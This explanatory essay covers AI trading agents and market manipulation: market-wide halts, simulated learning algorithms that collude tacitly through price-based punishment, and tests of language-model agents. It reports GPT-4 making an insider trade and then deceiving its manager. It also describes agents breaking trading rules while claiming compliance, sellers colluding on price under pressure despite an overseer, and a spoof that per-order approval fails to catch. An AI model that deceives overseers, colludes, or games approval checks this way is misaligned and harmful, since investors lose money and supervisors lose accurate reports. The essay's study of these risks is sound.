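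The Bank of England sounds more worried about control in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November. The report's summary says that AI agents have become more sophisticated, and that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to align and control them, both individually and in interacting groups. It links these developments mainly to cyber and operational risks, and to the danger that many firms depend on the same technology and suppliers. The summary does not mention manipulation, so the Bank's growing concern about agents is not evidence that they are already manipulating markets.

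### Would a market-wide stop help?

When firms trade as a herd, each sees only its own orders and has little reason to stop first. If it withdraws while the others continue, it may be left with assets that are losing value and no way to sell them. The firms' own kill switches can't solve this problem, but a central authority or an exchange could by stopping everyone at the same time.

The most serious objection is that switching off algorithms could make a fall in prices worse, because algorithms also supply most of the offers to buy in many markets. In the order book at the beginning, traders were bidding for 1,000 shares between 100.00 and 100.02. If algorithms had placed 80% of those bids and a regulator switched the algorithms off, bids for only 200 shares would remain. Before the stop, a pension fund could have sold 500 shares at 100.01 or better. After it, the fund could sell only 200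 and would have no buyers for the other 300 until someone offered a lower price.

The US flash crash of 6 May 2010 provides evidence for both sides. According to a joint CFTC and SEC staff report, many automated traders withdrew as prices fell, and the shortage of buyers deepened the fall. But prices began to recover just after an automatic five-second pause stopped all trading in the main share-index future. This suggests that a brief halt for all traders is safer than a stop for algorithms alone, although a longer halt would prevent people from selling when they urgently need to.

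Markets already have pauses of this kind. In the US, for example, share trading normally stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below its previous close. This rule applies whatever caused the fall, so it already covers a crash caused by AI agents. A new switch would add most if it acted earlier or stopped only the programs responsible, but someone would then have to identify those programs within minutes. On 2 May 2022, Citigroup's monitoring team had the bank's own order records and still did not recognise the bank's part in that day's market fall. A regulator would find this harder because it would have to examine orders from hundreds of firms.

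Traders who expect a halt may also sell before it starts, which pushes prices closer to the threshold that triggers it. China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016 and suspended it within a week, after it had closed the market early on two of its first four trading days. The stop might even create a new opportunity for manipulation, because a learning algorithm could learn to trigger it for profit. For example, the algorithm could sell borrowed shares when the market was already near the threshold, push prices past it, and buy the shares back after trading reopened, while other traders were still frightened.

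Another difficulty is that Citigroup's mistaken orders traded on exchanges in 13 countries, so a British switch would not have stopped them. Breeden called for international cooperation, but regulators would have to agree in advance on who could halt trading and when.

A narrower stop would be more useful against manipulation by a single algorithm. If firms passed on the labels that identify the algorithm behind each order, an exchange could suspend one algorithm and leave the others trading, so most of the bids would stay in the order book. The exchange would still have to decide which alerts were correct, and it might need the firm's help to sell whatever the algorithm had bought.

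## Learning algorithms that collude without communicating

Suspending a suspicious algorithm helps only if a single algorithm is responsible. Several learning algorithms can distort prices together while each looks normal on its own. Economists call it tacit collusion when competitors keep their profits above the competitive level without agreement or communication, which people find hard to sustain.

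In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a market to test whether learning programs can collude without communicating. Hall drew on earlier work from this project when he warned that Flo might learn to collude. The American Economic Review has asked Dou and colleagues to revise and resubmit the working paper.

### A market in which restraint pays

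The simulated market extends a model that the economist Albert Kyle published in 1985. In each period, people trade a new asset that expires at the end of the period, such as an option on its last day. The market has four kinds of participant:

- Speculators know exactly what the asset will pay. The main experiments have two.
- Noise traders buy and sell at random.
- "Information-insensitive" investors ignore the news. They sell when the price is above the asset's usual value and buy when it is below.
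- A market maker sees the combined orders of the speculators and noise traders, and sets a price that balances the cost of holding inventory against the risk of pricing the asset wrongly.

When one speculator buys, the price rises for the other too. Let *v* be what the asset will pay, *v̄* its usual value, *n* the number of speculators, and ξ the number of shares that the information-insensitive investors sell for each dollar the price rises above *v̄*. If ξ is large, competing speculators each buy about

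$$x_{\text{compete}}=\frac{\xi\,(v-\bar v)}{n+1}$$

while a cartel that maximised their joint profit would have each buy only

$$x_{\text{cartel}}=\frac{\xi\,(v-\bar v)}{2n}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the asset is usually worth $100, two speculators know it will pay $112, and ξ is 1,000. Leaving out noise, the results are:

| Shares each speculator buys | Price | Profit for each |
|---|---|---|
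| 4,000 (competition) | $108 | $16,000 |
| 3,500 | $107 | $17,500 |
| 3,000 (cartel) | $106 | $18,000 |

Each has an incentive to buy more than 3,000. If one buys 4,000 while the other buys 3,000, the price is $107, and the first earns $20,000 while the second earns $15,000.

Dou and colleagues measure collusion by where the speculators' average profit, π, falls between the two extremes:

$$\Delta=\frac{\pi-\pi_{\text{compete}}}{\pi_{\text{cartel}}-\pi_{\text{compete}}}$$

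On a scale where competition is 0 and a perfect cartel is 1, the programs reached about 0.75 when there was little noise, as the middle row of the table shows. Their profits were about 10% above the competitive level. A two-member cartel in this market can gain at most 12.5%, so the programs captured most of a fairly small possible gain. The possible gain grows with the number of speculators. With nine, a perfect cartel would multiply each one's profit by 2.8.

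Other traders pay for this collusion. In the low-noise experiment, each speculator earned about 54 units per period, and the information-insensitive investors lost about 108. Collusion added only about ten units to that loss. The investors would have lost the rest under competition too, because the speculators know more than they do. With more noise, the noise traders bore part of the loss. Collusion also made prices less accurate and the market less liquid, meaning that random orders moved the price more.

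### Punishment when prices are clear

Each speculator was a Q-learning program that chose among 15 order sizes. Its state consisted of the previous price, the previous asset's payoff and the current asset's payoff. It received no information about the other program's orders and could not send messages. The researchers ran each experiment 1,000 times, continuing each run until no program had changed its strategy for a million periods.

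Restraint can last without an agreement if breaking it shows in the price and proves costly later. In the example, suppose both programs buy 3,000 shares as long as the last price was near $106, but buy 4,000 for two periods after any price above $106.50. A program that buys 4,000 out of turn gains $2,000 once. If the news is equally good in the next two periods, it then earns $2,000 less in each. With later rewards discounted at 0.95 per period, this costs

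$$2{,}000\,(0.95+0.95^2)\approx 3{,}705$$

dollars, so breaking ranks doesn't pay. A single period of punishment would cost $1,900 and would not quite be enough.

The programs can arrive at this arrangement without any concept of punishment:

1. At first, both choose at random. Against a rival that is equally likely to buy 3,000 or 4,000, the larger order earns $18,000 on average and the smaller one $16,500. Both programs learn to prefer the larger order.
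2. As they experiment less, both regularly buy 4,000 and earn only $16,000. Their estimates for the larger order fall.
3. Occasional experiments then show that the smaller order does better after a moderate price. Once both programs buy less, the price stays moderate, which keeps them in the state where they buy less.
4. After a large price movement, the larger order still has the higher estimated value, so both buy heavily. This works as a punishment.

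Dou and colleagues tested the trained programs with an unexpected noise order that moved the price against them. When the order was about 0.25% of a speculator's usual order, the programs did not react. At 2.5%, 11.5% and 15%, both traded aggressively in the next period, by similar amounts each time, as a price threshold would produce. When the researchers forced one program to trade more for a single period, both traded aggressively in the next one and earned less than usual. In the most convincing test, they removed the last price from the programs' state, and Δ fell to zero.

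The arrangement works only if the speculators can tell from prices what the others did. Suppose noise in the example has a standard deviation of $5. The price then exceeds $106.50 about 46% of the time when both programs buy 3,000 and 54% of the time when one buys 4,000. Buying the extra 1,000 raises the chance of punishment by only eight percentage points, so it has an expected cost of about $300 and a gain of $2,000. Longer punishments would deter more, but the programs would trigger them almost half the time even when both had bought 3,000.

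The researchers prove that such schemes fail when noise is high enough. They also fail when there are few information-insensitive investors, because the market maker then focuses on pricing the asset accurately. Speculators must therefore trade cautiously to hide what they know, and the price reveals little about anyone's orders.

### Shared caution when prices are noisy

Profits still stayed above the competitive level in these markets. As noise increased, Δ first fell and then rose. At high noise, when the researchers forced one program to trade more, it earned more at the other's expense. The other program did not respond, and the first returned to its usual orders in the next period, so the threat of punishment cannot explain why the programs limited their trading.

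The explanation is the way the programs learn from bad luck. Suppose the rival buys 3,000 shares, and a program correctly values an order for 4,000 at $20,000 and one for 3,000 at $18,000. For simplicity, it ignores future rewards and has a learning rate of 0.1, ten times the rate in the study. It buys 4,000 just as noise traders push the price up by $8, and loses $12,000. Its new estimate for that order is

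$$0.9\times 20{,}000+0.1\times(-12{,}000)=16{,}800$$

The smaller order now looks better, so the program switches to it and stops collecting evidence about the larger one. If the noise had pushed the price down by $8, the larger order would have earned $52,000 and the program's estimate for it would have risen to $23,200. The program would have kept using the larger order, and ordinary results would have brought the estimate back towards $20,000.

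Underestimates can therefore last, whereas overestimates tend to correct themselves. Bad luck can also lower the estimate for the smaller order, but the same $8 shock would reduce it by $2,400 instead of $3,200. Over many shocks, the larger order is more likely to end up undervalued. If both programs develop this bias, each earns more because the other places smaller orders.

Dou and colleagues call the bias "over-pruning", and describe the two routes to collusion as "artificial intelligence" and "artificial stupidity". They acknowledge that the second may not count as collusion in the sense used in earlier research on pricing algorithms. An experiment with the discount factor supports the distinction. Giving future profits more weight in the programs strengthened collusion at low noise but had little effect at high noise, where collusion involved no future punishment.

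A similar bias can hurt the learners. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, describes an experiment by European Central Bank (ECB) researchers and others in which investors decide whether to withdraw their money from a mutual fund. The Q-learning investors all withdrew, even when the fund's investments were sound. The researchers attribute this to the "hot stove effect", in which a learner avoids an option after a bad experience and so never discovers that it is usually safe.

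Investors built on large language models never withdrew from a sound fund, but they behaved less predictably when the fund's condition was middling. Kazinnik said in an interview with the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) that Q-learning agents often "coordinate on the wrong thing". A regulator who sees many programs making the same trade therefore can't assume the trade benefits them.

### Programs that plan a bubble together

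Traders who buy less than they could are hard to accuse of manipulation, because nobody has to trade on everything they know. A second study by the same three economists, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), concerns conduct much closer to a traditional scheme. It describes a market that includes investors who buy because prices are rising, and arbitrageurs who could correct the price but have limited means. The speculators are programs that learn, and they have a planning module that estimates how today's trades will change the conditions they face later.

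*AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026), a paper for an ECB forum, describes how the programs learned to buy together after good news, pushing the price above the asset's true value. The trend-followers joined in, and the programs then wound down their positions together at a profit. Simpler Q-learning programs, which only react to past results, did not produce this pattern.

Such a scheme is harder to sustain than simple restraint. Suppose two programs each buy 1,000 shares at an average of $102, and trend-followers take the price to $108. If both programs sell gradually, they receive $106 a share and earn $4,000 each. If one sells everything first at an average of $107.50, it earns $5,500, while the other gets perhaps $103 a share and earns $1,000. The larger the bubble, the more a program gains by selling first. Punishment is also weak, because if a program fails to do its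 part early on, no large bubble forms and the others have little profit to withhold from it.

The programs overcame both problems with what Dou calls compounded price-trigger rules, a more elaborate form of the punishment in the first study. When trend-following was strong, they settled on strategies that created bubbles and made the market more fragile. Goldstein considers this more worrying for regulators than the first result because it threatens stability. These strategies could well count as manipulation under the EU's effects-based definition. Buying 3,000 shares instead of 4,000 probably would not, since a smaller order does not create a false impression of demand.

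### What a check on one algorithm would miss

Human feedback during training could make tacit collusion worse. Suppose a reviewer compares two records. In the first, the program buys 3,000 shares at $106 and earns $18,000. In the second, it buys 4,000 at $108 and earns $16,000. The first looks more careful and makes more money, so the reviewer will probably prefer it. A spoofing detector would not flag it either, because the program cancels no orders.

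Testing the program alone can't reveal collusion, because it has nobody to collude with until the tester adds another learner. Without a rival, the best strategy in the example is to buy 6,000 shares and earn $36,000, as any single well-informed trader would. Goldstein makes the same point about studying algorithms in isolation, since each algorithm's environment consists partly of the others.

Live monitoring for large orders is no more useful, because colluding algorithms place smaller orders than competing ones would. Investigators who look for an agreement will find no messages between the firms. Goldstein explains that regulators have traditionally required evidence of communication or intent before acting against collusion, and suggests that this approach may have to change for algorithms.

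Data from the whole market would help more, but they are ambiguous. Once the asset has paid $112, a regulator can calculate how much of the $12 of news had reached the price. In the example, the share is 67% under competition and 58% when Δ is 0.75. But a single informed trader, who has no one to collude with, would produce a share of 50%, and the regulator doesn't know how many traders had the news. The test becomes more useful as the number of informed traders grows, because nine competing speculators would bring the share to 90%.

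Researchers have found suspicious patterns in market data before. In 1994, the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that Nasdaq market makers rarely quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept spreads wide. Market makers in several leading stocks stopped avoiding odd eighths soon after the finding became public.

### The sceptics' case

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the financial writer Aaron Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion", asking how there can be secret agreements without agreements, or wrongdoing without intent. Dou and colleagues define collusion by conduct. The traders must earn more than they would under competition, and each must be able to gain in the short term by deviating at the others' expense. Brown has a point about blame, since nobody in the simulation did anything wrong, but other traders lose the same amount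 whatever the conduct is called.

Slow learning is a more serious problem. The programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle on their strategies. At one period per second during US trading hours, this would take about three to 8,500 years, and no market stays the same for that long. Dou and colleagues reply that firms train such programs in simulated markets before using them. Each of their own experiments, consisting of 1,000 runs, took at most six hours on 400 processor cores.

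This reply is only partly convincing, because the programs in the study learned together in one market. Programs from competing firms would learn in separate simulators, and each might then meet rivals that did not respond to its punishments. Over-pruning doesn't require programs to learn together, since each could acquire the bias in its own simulator. The speed objection is therefore stronger against collusion through punishment than against collusion through over-pruning.

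Real trading programs are also far more complex than a table with 15 order sizes. In Dou and colleagues' study, giving the programs more memory strengthened collusion through punishment, and the results held when the market maker was a Q-learning program too. They argue that over-pruning is a general feature of reinforcement learning, but they call their work a proof of concept and want others to extend it to deep learning. Warlick's deep Q-network often found honest strategies where Byrd's table had learned to spoof, so results from tables may not carry over to deep networks.

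High profits should also attract rivals. As the researchers increased the number of speculators to nine, Δ fell at high noise, and it also fell at low noise from four speculators onwards. Over-pruning would be especially easy for a newcomer to exploit, because it could trade more aggressively and keep the extra profit without provoking a response. Shared caution is therefore unlikely to last in a market with skilled and varied traders, unless newcomers lack the information or technology to compete. Collusion enforced by punishment could last somewhat longer, because a newcomer's aggressive trading would trigger the punishment.

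Some research on investment funds also suggests that AI erodes profits instead of protecting them. The Straits Times' *Wall Street’s AI race is fuelling new fears of crowded trading* describes a model by Shuchen Meng and Xupeng Chen in which the extra return from a profitable trading signal halves in about 18 months, down from five to seven years before AI use spread.

Nobody has shown that learning algorithms collude in a real financial market. Goldstein notes that researchers lack data on which traders use which algorithms. He considers the simulations credible because programs, unlike people in a laboratory, can't distinguish an experiment from the real world. This removes one source of error, but the simulated market may still differ from a real one in ways that affect whether algorithms collude. Reinforcement learning is no longer hypothetical in trading, though. Dou and colleagues point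 out that the US Securities and Exchange Commission has approved a Nasdaq order type that uses it.

### Remedies for a group of algorithms

Removing the last price from the programs' inputs ended collusion in the low-noise experiment. But a ban on using past prices would be impractical, and programs might infer the same information from other data. Dou and colleagues warn that limits on memory or complexity may prevent punishment but make over-pruning worse, because a program with less information is more likely to mistake bad luck for a bad strategy. Making prices less precise or publishing them later carries a similar risk and would leave honest traders less well informed.

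A firm could instead make its program less patient. In the earlier example, two periods of punishment deter a program only if γ + γ² > 1, where γ is its discount factor, so γ must be above about 0.62. In the study, collusion at low noise also weakened as γ fell. But a program with a low γ would be worse at any task that requires patience, such as selling a large holding slowly, and its owner would give up the profits from collusion.

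Variety among algorithms is another possible safeguard. Small differences are probably not enough, because collusion persisted across a broad range of learning rates and exploration rates. The ECB researchers' work with two kinds of investor suggests that differences in design may matter more, although a market that mixed them would have to be tested separately. The industry may be becoming less varied. Meng and Chen examined nearly a million fund holdings and found that portfolios had become more alike as AI use spread.

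The most promising remedy is to test several learners together, as Hall recommended. Project Logos already observes groups of agents, though it looks for herding. A test for collusion could follow the method of Dou and colleagues:

1. Train several programs together in a simulated market, at different levels of noise.
2. Calculate the competitive and cartel profits for that market, and find Δ.
3. Force one program to trade more aggressively for one period.
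4. Check whether the others respond in the next period, and whether the first program gained.

If the others respond by trading aggressively, the programs have probably learned to punish. If they don't and the first program gains, over-pruning is more likely. The tester needs many repetitions to distinguish a response from noise. Dou and colleagues averaged 10,000 simulated paths in each of their 1,000 runs.

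A firm that finds over-pruning in its program has a selfish reason to fix it, because the program is missing profitable trades. The firm could make the program try larger orders more often during training. A firm that finds punishment would lose money by correcting its own program, so regulation is more necessary in that case.

A firm can run the test with copies of its own program, but only a supervisor could bring together programs from competing firms. The firms could connect their programs to the supervisor's simulator without handing over the code. The supervisor would have to let the programs keep learning during the test, because testing them with fixed strategies could reveal existing collusion but not whether they would learn to collude later.

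## Language-model agents that place trades

The speculators in the collusion experiments learned by trading, but an agent built on a large language model has learned a great deal before it trades. Its developer trains it on vast amounts of text and then on human preferences, mainly for conversation, coding and office work. The people who give this feedback do not know that the model will trade. A customer or firm later connects it to market data and an order system and gives it a goal in words, such as "grow this account without large losses".

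Manipulation could arise differently in a language-model agent than in Byrd's learner, which found spoofing by trying large bids at random. The language model's training data probably included descriptions of spoofing and of the laws against it, so the agent could attempt spoofing on its first day, or refuse to. Trading profits usually don't change its parameters, so one successful spoof would not train it to try another, although an agent that keeps notes could repeat what worked. The owner usually can't retrain the model with a spoofing detector and has to rely on written instructions, account limits and monitoring.

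### GPT-4 and the insider tip

In *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure*, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn (2023) of Apollo Research tested how well a model's general training holds up under commercial pressure. They chose insider trading, or trading on important information that the public doesn't have. It is a separate offence from manipulation, but it raises the same question of whether a model will break a market rule to make money.

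GPT-4 played a trader at an investment firm in a text-only simulation. Its manager wrote that the firm was doing badly and needed better results. The model looked for promising trades without success. A colleague then mentioned an unannounced merger between two companies. The model had been told that management disapproved of insider trading, and nobody instructed it to use the tip or lie. After a trade, the manager asked for the reasons behind it, and then asked directly whether the model had known about the merger.

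GPT-4 made the forbidden trade in about three-quarters of the runs. It misreported its reasons to the manager in about 90% of those cases, and usually kept to the false account when the manager asked directly. Roughly two-thirds of all runs therefore ended with both an insider trade and a misleading report.

The researchers also added prohibitions to the model's instructions. General warnings against illegal conduct made the trade less likely, but only a strong prohibition that named insider trading reduced the rate to zero. An owner who relies on instructions may therefore have to anticipate each offence, much as a developer has to anticipate each pattern a detector should catch.

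Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, argues that the experiment does not show that GPT-4 intended to deceive. The researchers supplied the role, the pressure and the tip, so the model may have just been continuing a story about a desperate trader. The software also picked each word partly at random, and any misleading sentence became part of the text the model continued from.

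Shkolnikov suggests comparing how often a model denies insider trades it made with how often it confesses to ones it never made, because a trader gains only from the false denial. A model that denied 60% of the insider trades it made and confessed to 55% of those it never made would be mostly unreliable. If it confessed falsely only 2% of the time, the benefit of lying would be a likelier cause of its denials. In experiments on two families of open models, Shkolnikov found deceptive-looking answers without a deceptive mechanism. He also found direct evidence that what the recipient knew could affect a model's preference for a misleading answer.

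The people who sold shares to GPT-4 before the merger would lose the same amount under either interpretation. The distinction matters more to a prosecutor who has to prove intent.

### Newer models and explicit rules

GPT-4 dates from 2023, and its successors have faced different tests, so the rates cannot show a trend. In *ReguSim*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave recent models $100,000 of simulated money and three decisions a day for ten days. The rules resembled those of the US, mainland China or Hong Kong, or were deliberately weak or strict. Under the Chinese rules, for example, a model could not trade more than 10% away from the previous day's closing price or sell shares on the day it bought them. Software checked each order and rejected any that broke a rule or the account could not cover.

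The researchers also varied the model's instructions, including whether it should play a conservative or an aggressive trader:

| Model | Rejected orders, overall | Conservative trader | Aggressive trader | Sessions without any orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 8.9% | 3.2% | 14.6% | 42.5% |
| Claude Fable (Anthropic) | 11.5% | 9.2% | 13.7% | 10.7% |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 18.9% | 9.0% | 28.8% | 17.2% |

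Astra's low overall rate is misleading because sessions without orders count as zero. Without those sessions, Astra's rate is roughly 15% and Claude Fable's 13%. All three models had more rejections in the aggressive role, but they also traded more. An instruction to make money while avoiding detection had no consistent effect.

Some of these orders broke rules that the model could not have checked, because its instructions did not include how many shares it had bought that day. But when the researchers supplied the missing information, Astra's rate was still 7.8% and Claude Fable's 12.3%. In one session, an older model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, wrote that a share had risen 15.4%, beyond the 10% limit. It then tried to sell at that price and wrote that the order complied with every rule.

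None of these breaches was manipulation, since prices in the simulation did not react to orders. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested for spoofing in a market where prices could react. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 received the order book once a minute for 12 minutes and had to either buy 40 lots cheaply or act as market makers. In some runs, an imbalance in the order book moved the price, so large fake bids could have been profitable.

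Neither Sonnet nor Haiku triggered a spoofing alert in 1,680 sessions. The alerts they did trigger all came from market making and were for self-matches, in which an agent's new order trades with one of its own waiting orders. Traders sometimes do this deliberately to feign activity, which is called wash trading, but here it looks more like carelessness. Sonnet self-matched in 10 of 30 sessions without controls and in 2 of 30 with a one-sentence reminder about conduct. The reminder had no detectable benefit for Haiku and reduced its trading.

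A gate that automatically checked each order eliminated the self-matches by rejecting them. Nandi and colleagues point out that, with the gate in place, an absence of alerts is not evidence that the agent's choices have improved. The gate also reduced Sonnet's completed two-sided trading by about 15%, mainly because it limited the number of prices at which the model could have orders waiting.

When the researchers asked Sonnet to design a spoofing strategy, it refused in all 240 rounds. This is encouraging, but the request made the purpose obvious. If an agent with an ordinary profit goal began spoofing, it would do so through a series of ordinary orders, with no explicit request to recognise and refuse. With only twelve decisions, the models also had little chance to discover that large bids moved the price. The results are good evidence that these two models do not start spoofing immediately,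 but weaker evidence about an agent that trades for months and remembers which trades made money.

### Collusion when the boss is watching

Memory can also let language models collude without any change to their parameters. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes an experiment by Fish and colleagues (2024) in which GPT-4 agents set the prices of competing products for 300 periods. The agents had a record of recent results and an instruction to maximise long-run profit, and they settled on prices above the competitive level.

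Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) studied a setting closer to a financial market in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*. Five sellers and five buyers, all language models, traded lots of metal over 30 rounds. A lot was worth $80 to a seller and $100 to a buyer, so the researchers took $90 as the competitive price. In the basic version, the sellers were copies of GPT-4.1 and could send each other messages.

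The researchers then varied the messages sellers received from people in authority. One group received a threat from the chief executive to decommission agents that did not keep healthy profit margins. Another was warned that an overseer was reading their messages and that they would lose their trading licence if they colluded. A third received both warnings.

| Sellers' instructions | Average trade price |
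|---|---|
| No extra message | $90.52 |
| Overseer | $86.24 |
| Pressure from the chief executive | $96.26 |
| Both | $96.16 |

Oversight lowered prices when it was the only message, but had almost no effect once the chief executive demanded profit. The pressured sellers did not clearly earn more in total, probably because they held out for prices that many buyers refused. A firm that tests its agent under a neutral instruction could therefore miss how the agent behaves when a manager adds an urgent one. The overseer read only the messages, so sellers could still coordinate through their prices, as the speculators in the previous experiments did.

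Sellers built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet compromised more with buyers, and a mixture of the two models produced an average price of $89.37. Both models are now old, and the comparison of sessions with and without messages rests on only ten of each. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of the field, calls tacit collusion plausible but treats simulations mainly as a way to generate hypotheses about real markets.

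### Agents with real money

Ordinary investors can already let such agents trade with real money. On 27 May 2026, the US broker Robinhood announced separate accounts in which a customer's AI agent can trade shares. The agent can spend only what the customer has put into that account, according to Bloomberg's *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Robinhood opens its platform to AI agents* (2026) reports that customers connect agents made by other companies through Robinhood's servers. In September, Robinhood added agents inside its own app, according to Asianet Newsable's *HOOD Stock Drops 5% After-Hours*.

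Robinhood counted more than 70,000 agent accounts by early July, The Information reports. A later article on the legal and professional commentary site Mondaq cites the company as saying that more than 150,000 customers have opened one since May. Those customers are about 0.5% of the 28.7 million with funded accounts reported in Crypto Valley Journal's *Robinhood misses profit estimates after crypto slump*. Both counts come from Robinhood, and neither shows how many of the accounts trade regularly or how much money they hold.

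Some people build their own trading agents instead of using a broker's product. In CNA's *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That’s terrifying*, a Canadian hydrologist with no trading experience describes using an AI coding tool to build an agent that trades on prediction markets day and night without supervision. He points out that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee judges the risk by what the financial system has adopted, and that surveys of firms will not include people like him.

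Professional traders are more hesitant. *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, November 2026) reported that traders expected the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to protect their jobs for some time. This fits the UK survey described at the beginning, which found very few highly autonomous agents.

Poor returns may be another reason to wait. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) tested six general-purpose models on historical prices and news and found no run with a significant alpha, the return left after accounting for market exposure. Alpha Arena, a public contest, gave six models $10,000 each to trade on a cryptocurrency exchange. But *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) notes that such contests publish profits and losses without records of how the agents operated, so the results can't show whether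 a winner traded fairly.

### What a person sees before approving

Robinhood's agents can carry out a strategy without a person approving each trade. They show a preview of an order "where appropriate", according to InvestmentNews' *Robinhood just made a bold move into AI-powered trading*, and customers can choose to approve every credit card charge. Even if a person approved every order, the protection against manipulation would still depend on what the preview shows.

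Suppose an agent asks its owner to approve each message in the five-step spoof. It first asks to buy 200 shares at 100.04. It then asks to bid for 3,000 more at 100.01, which looks like an attempt to get a better price. When the market rises, it asks to move the bid up to 100.07. It then asks to sell the 200 shares at a profit, and finally to cancel the bid because the price is now too high. A reasonable owner could approve every request. A preview that also showed the agent's other open orders would at least reveal, at the fourth request, that the agent was selling 200 shares while bidding for 3,000.

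Requiring approval would slow this spoof and might spoil it, but would also delay honest trades. An agent that makes one decision a minute, like those in TradeGauntlet, makes 390 in a normal US trading day. Few owners would read that many previews carefully, and the Citigroup trader overrode hundreds of warnings with one click.

The agent's explanation can make a reviewer's judgment worse. Luo and colleagues gave four models 256 orders that DeepSeek V4 Pro had placed, half of which the software had rejected, and asked which were acceptable. Claude Fable wrongly accepted 6% of the rejected orders when it saw only the order, the rules and the state of the account. When it also saw DeepSeek's reasoning and assurances of compliance, it accepted 15%. Telling it to check the order against the rules reduced this to under 2%. Claude Fable accepted every valid order in all three conditions, so the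 instruction did not reduce errors by making it reject valid orders too.

The effect was clear only for Claude Fable, and the reviewers were models rather than people. But people also accepted more wrong answers from the models that Wen and colleagues had trained on human feedback. It therefore seems sensible for an approval screen to show the agent's reasons only after the person has checked the order, the limits and the agent's recent cancellations.

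A firm that wants software to check an agent's trades may do better with a simpler program than with a second language model. In another of Luo and colleagues' tests, four language models looked for manipulation in simulated trading records. The best scored 70.9% on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Logistic regression, a basic statistical method, scored 89.2% after training on 900 labelled examples. It identified every spoof in the set without a false alarm, although the simulated spoofs were probably easier to recognise than real ones.

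Numerical limits do not require a person or a model to approve each order. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* recommends setting limits on cash and market exposure both in the agent's instructions and in the account itself. If the model misreads the instructions, the account limits can still block the order. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) examined seven academic trading agents with published code and found that none enforced a stop-loss or a position limit outside the language model.

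### The decision moves into the mandate

If nobody approves individual orders, the important human decision is the mandate, which is the goal and limits the customer gives the agent. The Mondaq article shows how a person can misuse even a precise mandate. An executive has a £1 million portfolio that includes £250,000 of shares in their employer. They tell an agent to keep those shares below 25% of the portfolio, then move £200,000 of cash to an account the agent does not monitor. The shares now make up 31% of the remaining £800,000, so the agent has to sell just over £50,000 of them.

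The transfer may be innocent. But if the executive moved the money because they knew that bad results were coming, they may have used inside information without ever telling the agent to sell. UK law bans both direct and indirect insider dealing. An investigator would have to examine the transfer as well as the agent's instructions and trades, which would show only that the rule had worked as written.

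A broad mandate, such as "manage my exposure prudently", leaves more decisions to the agent. The article argues that people then influence its trading through the mandate, the data and the limits. An instruction the executive gave before learning the news may not protect them, particularly if they could still change or withdraw it. The article also warns against letting an investment agent share memory or data with an assistant that reads board papers, because the agent could then trade on the assistant's information.

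The same reasoning applies to manipulation. A customer who asks for the highest possible profit sets much the same goal that Byrd's learner was pursuing when it learned to spoof. A better mandate would list the forbidden conduct, limit the size of waiting orders and specify when the agent must stop and ask. The customer should also approve changes to the model, because a developer's update can change how the agent behaves under the same mandate.

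### Who answers for a manipulative order?

If a customer connects an outside company's model to a brokerage account, asks it to make money, and the model spoofs, the customer chose the goal and keeps the profit. But under the American definition of spoofing, a prosecutor still has to find someone who intended to cancel the bids. Requiring the customer to approve individual orders could make that intent easier to prove, because a customer who repeatedly approved large bids and their cancellation would find it harder to claim ignorance. A customer who saw only separate previews might still have a good defence.

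The SEC's market access rule requires brokers to control all orders they send to an exchange, including those generated by a customer's software. Nandi and colleagues tested a cap on the total size of an agent's waiting orders, and they note that the rule does not prescribe this cap. Article 15 of RTS 6 does not prescribe it either.

FINRA's annual oversight report for 2026 was its first to discuss the risks of agents, and it reminded firms that they remain responsible when they use generative AI (Debevoise, *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report*, 2025). In the report's *GenAI* section, FINRA suggests that firms consider where to put a human in the loop and how to track and restrict an agent's actions.

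FINRA published further observations on 27 January 2026, according to Orrick's *FINRA publishes agentic AI overview within financial services* (2026). In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert, a senior FINRA executive, listed trade execution among the uses that firms were beginning to explore. He warned that agents may act without human approval or beyond the authority the user meant to give them, and that a badly designed reward could harm investors or markets. His post created no new duties, and InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* reported that there were no formal rule changes yet.

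These statements mainly concern agents that firms use themselves. It is less clear how much a broker must know about an agent that a customer connects. The UK regulators' principle that an organisation remains responsible for the agents it deploys is also harder to apply when a private customer connects the agent. Robinhood's case for limiting its involvement is weaker for the agents inside its own app.

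The model's developer is the party least directly involved in the trade, and FINRA's statements place no duties on it. But it controlled the training and may be the only party that can correct a fault that appears in thousands of accounts at different brokers. The hydrologist writing for CNA wants AI companies to monitor and disclose how much people use their models for autonomous trading, because these companies can see the requests. But a developer does not receive the exchange's records, and it would see nothing if a customer ran an open model on their own computer.
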